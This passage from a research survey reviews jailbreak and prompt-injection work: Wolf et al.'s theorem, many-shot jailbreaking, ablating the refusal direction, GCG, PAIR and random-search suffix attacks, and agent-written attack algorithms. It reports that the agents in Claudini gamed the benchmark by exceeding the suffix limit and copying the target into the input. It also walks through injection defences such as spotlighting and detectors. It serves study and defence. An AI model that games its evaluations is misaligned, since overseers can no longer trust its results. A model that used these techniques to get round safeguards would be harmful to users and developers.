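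Wei and colleagues proposed "safety-capability parity" as a remedy, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't read Base64, for example, will miss a harmful request written in it.

### A theorem on long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, went further and tried to prove that some prompt will always defeat safety training. They describe a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

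P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of P₋ before anyone has typed a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). The theorem assumes that:

- α may be tiny but is greater than zero;
- P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt;
- in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence separates the two components by a KL divergence of more than β on average.

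Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

This follows from Bayes' rule, because each sentence typical of P₋ is evidence that the text comes from P₋ and raises the log odds by more than β on average. If α = e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion), β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 ≈ 2.4, so three sentences are enough. These values of α and β lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

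Other protections force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. If the system generates n replies and keeps the best, the attacker needs only log(n)/β more sentences. A protective system prompt raises the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

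Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory by training a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and using it in place of P₋. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original model, it began to behave the same way after about three, as the fitted values of α and β predicted. The behaviours they tested were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from giving instructions for a weapon.

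The first assumption is easy to meet, since a language model gives almost any text some small probability. The second is much harder to meet because it requires part of the model to stay bad under every possible prompt. A model that sometimes starts a harmful answer but then breaks it off might have no such part. The theorem covers only the model itself, so it doesn't rule out protection by a separate safety classifier.

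Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the chat model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Longer prompts made another kind of jailbreak possible. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) filled prompts with hundreds of demonstrations of bad behaviour, typically invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real request at the end. These prompts would have been too long for models at the start of 2023. According to Anthropic's blog post about the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models could then take in only about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, but the limit had since grown dramatically.

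On Claude 2.0, the share of harmful replies rose as the number of examples increased towards 256. Anil and colleagues also measured how probable a harmful reply became, on models that included GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. With n examples, the negative logarithm of its probability p roughly followed a power law,

−log p ≈ C · n⁻ᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model and the task. To see what this means, take made-up values of C = 16 and a = 0.5. With 4 examples, −log p is 8 and the reply has a probability of 0.03%. With 256 examples, −log p is 1 and the probability is 37%. A developer who tested only short prompts would see almost no harmful replies and might conclude that the model was safe.

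Performance on ordinary tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of curve. This suggests that the attack uses in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. If so, a developer can't simply remove this ability, because users depend on it. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the attack was more effective on larger models, in line with Wei and colleagues' warning about scale.

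The result also resembles Wolf and colleagues' theorem, in that each example is further evidence about which behaviour to continue. In the theorem, however, the odds grow exponentially with the number of sentences, which is faster than a power law. Both can still be right, because the theorem describes prompts sampled from the bad component itself, and Wolf and colleagues also have a version in which each further sentence separates the components less.

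### A direction for refusal

The explanations so far treat the model as a closed box. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked inside 13 openly available chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. At each layer, a network represents each token as a vector of activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged these vectors over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

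r = (mean for harmful) − (mean for harmless).

They calculated r at several layers and token positions and kept the one that worked best. They then tested it in both directions. Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x with

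x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x),

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This subtracts the part of x that points along r and leaves the rest alone. If r̂ is (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The models then answered most harmful requests they had refused before. Anyone with the weights can make the same change permanently, and Arditi and colleagues estimated the cost at under $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning barely moved.

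The size of the effect varied. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen 7B answered 79.2% after the change, up from 7.0%. Llama 2 7B answered 79.9% with no system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. Llama could evidently still refuse some requests without the direction.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a jailbreak of the kind that automated search produces, in which a meaningless string is added to a request. They tested only one such string, and only on the smallest Qwen model. The string almost eliminated the refusal direction's activity, while a random string of the same length had little effect. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but adding the string shifted their attention to the string.

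Later studies have weakened the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each had its own direction, and some ability to refuse remained after the researchers removed one. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. Removing one direction is often enough to disable most refusals, as Arditi and colleagues showed, but it doesn't remove everything involved in refusal.

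*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from two newer open models and found that requiring a multiple-choice answer makes a model less likely to refuse. A multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge may therefore reveal little about whether the model would refuse the same question in a chat.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produce different patterns in the inner layers of several open models. Some of these were base models, which have had no safety training, so the patterns can't all come from a refusal mechanism. They may partly reflect the form of jailbreaks, which tend to be long and full of instructions. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to tell from ordinary prompts does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

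### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests tested with one of two stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama 2 7B begin with a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal, because it already learned how refusals continue during pretraining.

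To see whether chat models rely on this shortcut, they took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and computed

KL( π_aligned(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

for each position k. This compares the chat model's prediction of the next token with the base model's, given the request x and the harmful answer up to that point. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer and let the chat models continue, the success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

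Qi and colleagues argue that training rarely teaches a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. Few people would write an example in which an assistant starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, so once it always opens with a refusal, it is almost never penalized for what it would say after a harmful opening.

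This explains several attacks. Requiring the response to begin with agreement gets past the protected tokens directly. Automated searches for jailbreaks usually look for a string that makes an affirmative opening likely. Even repeated random sampling may eventually produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

It may also explain why further training removes refusals so easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with answers. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four training steps and to 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. The attack became less effective when they limited how far training could change those predictions, which is better evidence for the explanation than the pattern of changes alone.

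*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), an earlier paper by Qi and others published at ICLR 2024, found that training on common, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. A company that adapts a model to its own business may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

### Where the explanations conflict

Qi and colleagues' measurement fits Wolf and colleagues' mixture quite well. If safety training mainly reduces the weight of P₋, the chat model and the base model will differ most before the reply begins. Each harmful token then shifts both models towards P₋, so their predictions converge. Forcing a model to start a harmful answer has much the same effect as giving it a prompt full of bad behaviour.

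The papers differ more on what a developer can do. Wei and colleagues argue that the training objective itself contains competing aims, and that resolving the conflict may require building in human values from pretraining. Qi and colleagues treat the weakness at the start of a reply as a shortcut that better data can remove. They trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made several common attacks less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from a staged form of preference training. Averaged over three models, the staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the reply.

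At least part of the failure thus came from how developers trained the models, and they can correct that part. But these results don't settle the dispute, because deeper training helps most when the model would normally refuse and the attack gets it past the opening of its response. It helps less when a request is written in an unfamiliar code and never prompts a refusal.

Researchers also disagree about whether a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues' string drew the model's attention away from the harmful words, which suggests that it may not. But they cite earlier work in which such strings hardly changed the model's representation of harm. A 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which *Minionese* also describes, may reconcile these findings. It found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction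 while the harmfulness direction stayed active.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) points to the same conclusion. Its researchers inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies and examined the network's activations there. Activations at these tokens indicated harm more clearly the later the tokens were inserted, although activations at the reply's ordinary tokens indicated it only weakly. In these cases the model had the information it needed to refuse but did not act on it. It is less clear whether the same is true of requests in code, where Wei and colleagues' second explanation applies best.

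Jailbreaks remain a problem for newer models. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks published since 2022. They ran nine of them on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests may still comply when jailbroken. Some newer attacks also target abilities that the models of 2023 lacked. One has the model work through a long stretch of harmless reasoning before a harmful request, which makes it less likely to refuse.

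## Automated search for jailbreaks

People wrote most of the early jailbreaks by hand. Researchers already had search methods that could fool text classifiers and make GPT-2 produce racist text, but at first these methods mostly failed on chat models with safety training.

### Robust models or weak attacks?

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two existing attack methods, ARCA and GBDA, on three open models. Each attack could change up to 30 tokens of a user's message and succeeded if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA, the stronger method, succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2 but at most 8% on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such replies. The chat format made the attack harder because the software adds a marker after the user's message, so the attacker doesn't control the tokens just before the reply.

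Either Vicuna was robust, or the searches were too weak to find inputs that would work. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues gave the searches puzzles with known solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack", but an open bracket earlier in the text can make it predict a closing bracket instead. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of passages like this and chose the rarest prediction as the goal. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%. The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of robustness. Biggio and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2013, when neural networks seemed robust only because the search had stalled.

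Attacks through images worked far better. Some chat models accept pictures, which they convert into vectors and process together with the vectors for words. Pixel values can change gradually, so an attacker can use gradients to calculate how changes to the picture would affect the reply. Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack three open systems this way, and every attack produced the toxic text they wanted.

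They conjectured that a better search would do the same with text alone. The image result made this plausible by showing that some vectors make a chat model produce harmful text, but He and Glass had found in 2018 that such vectors may not correspond to any real words.

### Making agreement likely

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that the conjecture was right. Their attack leaves the user's request x unchanged and adds a string of tokens, the suffix s, after it. It looks for the suffix that minimises

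L(s) = −log p(t | x, s),

where t is an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. A loss of 5 means that this opening has a probability of 0.7%, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. The attack doesn't specify the rest of the reply, because a model that has begun by agreeing will usually carry on.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would fit only one request, and would be just one of many ways to word it. With a single word of agreement as the target, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless. A target that also restates the request keeps the reply on topic.

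Zou and colleagues called their search method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It is nearly the same as AutoPrompt, which uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on each and keeps the best. But AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG tests a random sample of promising swaps across all positions in the suffix. In a harder test, where the model had to output an exact harmful sentence, this change raised the success rate from 3% to 57% on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 25% to 88% on Vicuna.

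To find one suffix that works for many requests xⱼ on several models m, they added up the losses:

min over s of Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(tⱼ | xⱼ, s).

The search began with one request and added another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix built from 25 requests on a single model also worked on most of 100 new requests to that model (98% for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2 7B Chat). This extended the universal triggers of 2019 to jailbreaks.

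### Transfer to commercial models

Zou and colleagues then built suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and tested the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the share of 388 harmful requests that each model tried to answer.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
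| Request plus an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row allows four tries per request. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 also use a looser standard than the others, counting a success if any of eight replies complied. Elsewhere, the paper gives the best rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as 87.9% and 53.6%.

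Zou and colleagues suspected that the rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues also thought that Claude's chat website screened messages before they reached the model. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the models used to build it.

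Suffixes transferred less often in later tests. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the suffixes that worked on Vicuna, 57% also worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and none on two Claude models. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that 4 of 50 suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. Both groups tested newer versions of the GPT models and used suffixes built on Vicuna alone. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models to resist these attacks, or that meaningless strings may transfer less well than ordinary sentences.

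Companies can change a commercial model without telling anyone, so Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, focused on 13 open models. They repeated the search three times on each combination of models that Zou and colleagues had used, and measured how much the suffixes raised the rate of harmful replies. The suffixes sometimes worked on other models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B, all trained on human or AI preferences between replies. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. Direct attacks on the 13B version, using its weights, raised the rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

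Models that had learned to refuse from example replies alone, such as Vicuna, were much easier to attack, even when they refused plain requests. Success on Vicuna therefore did not reliably predict success on models with more thorough safety training.

The two groups also judged success differently. Zou and colleagues automatically checked replies for common refusal phrases, while Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful content. Chao and colleagues compared both methods with human labels on 100 replies. The phrase check wrongly counted 23% of failed jailbreaks as successes, and Llama Guard missed 47% of successful ones. Zou and colleagues' rates are therefore probably too high, and Meade and colleagues' too low. But missing 47% of successes would only lower a true rate of 50% to about 27%, so the choice of judge can't explain the zeros.

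Meade and colleagues say their results do not contradict those of Zou and colleagues. They too saw transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. They don't rule out that a suffix could transfer to well-trained models, but they dispute that the search finds such suffixes reliably. The journal version has a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, and its abstract calls the suffixes "not consistently transferable" instead of "not universal".

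Individual suffixes also differ greatly in how many requests they work on. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 suffixes for Gemma 2, each built for a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Reporting only the best suffix will therefore give a very different result from reporting the average.

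In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues looked for the cause of these differences. They built 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models and measured their effect on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. Suffixes transferred best when the request alone activated this direction only weakly and the suffix pushed strongly against it. Similarity in meaning between requests had little effect. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. This fits both sides of the dispute, since Zou and colleagues found the most transfer to models with weaker or closely related training, and Meade and colleagues found the least to models with strong safety training.

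### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can't rely on transfer has to search on the target itself, usually without its weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide black-box attackers into those who can see the probabilities of output tokens and those who see only the text of replies. The main kinds of search need different levels of access:

| Search method | Access needed | What the search tries to increase |
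|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Weights | Probability of an opening that agrees |
| Random search | Token probabilities | Probability of a first word that agrees |
| Language model as attacker | Replies | A judge's score for one reply |
| Reinforcement learning | Replies | The attacking model's expected score, by changing its weights |

Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, a method in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacking model receives the answer and the score, explains what to improve and writes a new prompt. Perez and colleagues had already used a language model to write test questions in 2022, but PAIR keeps revising its attack on a single request. Its prompts are also ordinary sentences, so a filter that looks for gibberish won't catch them.

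PAIR typically needed a few dozen queries for each success, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. On a set of 100 harmful requests, it succeeded on 48% with GPT-4 and 73% with Gemini Pro, but only 4% with Llama 2 7B Chat and none with Claude 2.1. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% transferred to GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's suffixes.

Mehrotra and colleagues improved the method by having the attacking model write several variations of each prompt. A second model discards variations that have drifted off topic, and after the target answers, the search keeps only the highest-scoring prompts. In tests, this raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 60% to 90% and reduced the average number of queries from 39.6 to 28.8. They also tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with each part removed in turn. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with an average of 22.5 queries. The success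 rate fell to 48% when the attacking model wrote only one variation at a time. It fell to 72% without the off-topic check, and the average number of queries rose to 55.4.

But their method succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 54% for GCG, so access to the weights could still make a large difference.

### Random search

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024; ICLR 2025) showed that an attacker could break Llama 2 without gradients. The attack combines a handwritten prompt template, adapted to some of the models, with a suffix found by random search. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. On the models that were hardest to break, the search for harder requests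 started from a suffix found for an easy one.

They reported success on all 50 test requests for every model in their main comparison, including three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4o and several versions of Claude. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the model's reply 10 out of 10. The best earlier results for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat were 30% and 38%, but those came from other researchers, who used different requests and sometimes different judges.

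Random search does not account for all of this success. The handwritten template alone was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for Claude, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used a feature that let users write the beginning of the reply, or reused an attack built on GPT-4 Turbo. They also noticed several false positives from the judge on Claude 2.1. The results are strong evidence that a determined attacker could break the leading models of the time, but not that a single algorithm could break them all.

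These attacks depend on details of a company's interface. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, two earlier search attacks on OpenAI's models used one setting to work out token probabilities, so they stopped working when the company changed it.

### Training the attacker

In PAIR, the attacking model's weights stay fixed, and it learns only from the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. Nasr and colleagues use a method that compares each attempt with others from the same group. In simplified form, if n prompts receive scores r₁, …, rₙ with average r̄, training makes prompt i more likely or less likely in proportion to

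rᵢ − r̄.

Suppose one of eight prompts succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0. The average is 0.125, so training weights the successful prompt by +0.875 and each of the others by −0.125. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the attacking model learns nothing. This is a serious problem with a well-protected target, where nearly every early attempt fails.

*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) trains an attacking model in stages. The model first imitates known jailbreaks. It is then rewarded for varied and consistent attacks, and only later for successful ones, with the difficulty rising gradually. *Red-TTT* (2026) continues training the attacking model during the attack, so that it adapts to a particular target and request. It also rewards the best attempt in a group instead of the average, since an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

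Nasr and colleagues think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with text. However, they also found that human experts could outperform their automated search.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

In all of these methods, people designed the search. *Claudini* (March 2026) gave that job to a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6. The agent started with more than 30 existing attack algorithms, their results, and a program that scored new algorithms under a fixed computing budget. It read the results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next one. The agent wrote programs that search for jailbreaks, whereas the attacking model in PAIR writes the jailbreaks itself.

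One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to get a harmful message labelled safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of these, and the best new one on 80%. A second, independent run reached 75%. For each run, the researchers reported whichever of about 100 versions did best on the 40 test requests, so these figures may be slightly too high.

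Another experiment's result is less likely to be due to a lucky choice, because it tested the algorithms on a different model from those used to develop them. The agents developed algorithms that forced three small open models to output random tokens. The researchers then used the best of these against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The new algorithms made it output a chosen word in all 50 tests. The best existing method succeeded in 82%, even after the researchers had tuned its settings automatically. However, forcing a model to output one harmless word is much easier than making an agent steal data, and all the algorithms require the target's weights.

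Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas mainly helped a search that had got stuck. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG to start from, its best loss on one task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection of methods. The agents also looked for ways around the rules. After running out of real improvements, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and tried many random starting points, which improved its score in development but not on new requests. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that it could copy the required output into the input.

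Other researchers have adopted the same approach. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks and gets detailed feedback from three judges. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) argues that such systems record which attacks worked but not the conditions that made them work. Its method saves explanations that later tests can disprove.

*Claudini* proposes that anyone who publishes a defence should first test it against attack algorithms that an agent has developed for that purpose. It calls this the minimum standard and says that a defence which fails has no credible claim to be robust. It also recommends comparing new attacks with well-tuned versions of old ones, because default settings can make an old method look weaker than it is. The test requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models but an outside attacker may not. Passing the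 test would prove much less than failing it, because *Claudini* expects better agents to find stronger attacks.

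## Prompt injection and its defences

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user works against the developer, because the attacker is usually a third party working against a user who has asked for something harmless. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *PIPETTE*, based on who controls the input.

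A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing is not an adequate defence against prompt injection. If an assistant refuses to summarise an email because it contains an instruction, the attack fails but the user gets no summary. The assistant has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email. Safety training helps little with this, because the injected request is often harmless in itself. An assistant should forward an invoice if its user asks, but not if the request comes from a stranger's email, so the model has to consider the source of a request as well as its content.

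### The first descriptions

The company Preamble privately reported GPT-3's vulnerability to prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made its report public that September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Its paper on the problem, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), appeared on 5 September. The paper describes a major vulnerability in GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and finds that handwritten inputs made several models much worse at classifying text.

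Six days later, an example from Riley Goodside caught people's attention. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence containing an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a joke phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained why the trick was a security problem. Companies were already building products that added a customer's text to their own instructions and sent both to GPT-3. That week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten the president. A Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had already asked about "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May, and Willison later credited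 this user with coining the term.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often prompt injection worked on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's website. They made the strongest GPT-3 model print a hostile sentence of their choice in up to 58.6% of attempts, and a harmless one in 70%. With the smallest model, the rate for the hostile sentence was 13.8%. Models that follow instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Attempts to make the application reveal its own prompt worked at most 23.6% of the time.

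In these tests the attacker was the application's user and the victim was the company that built it. Researchers now call this direct prompt injection. It overlaps with jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both, but in direct prompt injection the user overrides the application's instructions and doesn't have to ask for anything the model was trained to refuse.

### Instructions in other people's text

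Prompt injection does little harm when it makes a translation service print a joke, but the danger grew when assistants began to read web pages and email. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves instructions where an assistant will read them, without having to contact the assistant directly. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4.

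In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, hidden text on a web page made Bing Chat try to talk the user into giving away personal information. In another, an email assistant passed the injected message on to the user's contacts, so the message could spread like a computer worm. An assistant with a memory could also save an injection and obey it again in a later session. Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded.

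### A definition and a benchmark

Liu, Jia and colleagues gave a formal definition in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, published at USENIX Security in 2024. An application joins an instruction s to some data x and sends both to a model f, which returns f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker has another task, with instruction s′ and data x′. An injection replaces x with an altered version x̃, so that f(s ⊕ x̃) carries out the attacker's task instead of the original one. The simplest version puts the attacker's text at the end:

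x̃ = x ⊕ s′ ⊕ x′.

Suppose the instruction s is to summarise an email, and the email x is about lunch. The attacker adds a sentence s′ to the email, telling the assistant to reply with the word "banana". This task needs no data, so x′ is empty. Other attacks insert text before s′, for example to make the first task look finished. Liu and colleagues described all these attacks with one formula, which let them compare five attacks and ten defences on ten models and seven tasks.

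The word "instead" suits a single answer better than an agent, which can do both tasks. He and colleagues attacked Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model with no defences, on 40 pairs of tasks. Under the stronger of two automated searches, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 70% of the pairs and the user's task in 97.5%. It therefore did both in at least 67.5% of them, and a user who looked only at the result would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

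AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, tests for both outcomes. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel service and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that combine a user task with an injection. Programs check what the agent did, so the results don't depend on a model acting as judge. Researchers usually report three figures:

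- how often the agent completes the user's task when nobody attacks;
- how often it completes the user's task under attack;
- how often it carries out the attacker's task.

An agent that always stops and does nothing would have a perfect score on the last measure and zero on the other two.

### How far the comparison with SQL goes

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, a familiar attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in SQL. A careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a username. If the visitor types a username that ends with a command to delete a table, the database runs that command too.

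Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the username separately. The database treats the username only as a value, so nothing in it can change the command.

Willison hoped that language models could take instructions and data separately, as databases do with parameterised SQL queries. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for them, but injections in the data field still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), published four days after he proposed the name "prompt injection", Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat this attack reliably. By April 2023 he thought that a model that truly separated instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current designs.

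In a December 2025 blog post, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it does not separate data from commands. He says developers should therefore limit the damage a model can do, and should not use one where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

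Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can outweigh its role markers, which supports this argument. But the argument applies to the model, and a developer also controls the software around it. The developer can use that software to set what the system will do before any untrusted text arrives, much as a parameterised query sets the structure of a database command before user input is added.

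### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change only how the text is formatted. The day after the original example, Goodside suggested putting the text to be translated inside quotation marks, in a fixed format. Brian Mastenbrook soon got round this with text that appeared to close the quotation and begin a new translation.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft developed the idea further in 2024 under the name spotlighting. One version puts special markers around untrusted text. Another puts a marker between all its words, so that the reminder repeats throughout the passage. A third encodes the whole text, for example in Base64, which works only if the model can decode it. In their experiments, spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%.

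The version that only puts markers around the text did much worse in tests by He and colleagues. They tried it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers of a chat. The attack worked on 45.7% of 420 task pairs with the defence and 46.2% without it. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text reduced the rate to 17.4%. Marking may therefore stop crude injections but do little against an attacker who can imitate the format.

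Another approach is to search the text for injections and remove them. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A second language model can act as the detector, but the attacker can write instructions for that model too. Willison's original post included an example in which the injected text contained an instruction to report that nothing was wrong, and the detector followed it.

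A detector that catches injections can still prevent the agent from completing the user's task. PromptGuard, a classifier for injections, reduced the success rate of the ChatInject attack on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%. But the agent discarded every document that PromptGuard flagged, along with any information in it that the user needed, and completed 16.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 31.9% without a defence.

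### Training a model to rank instructions

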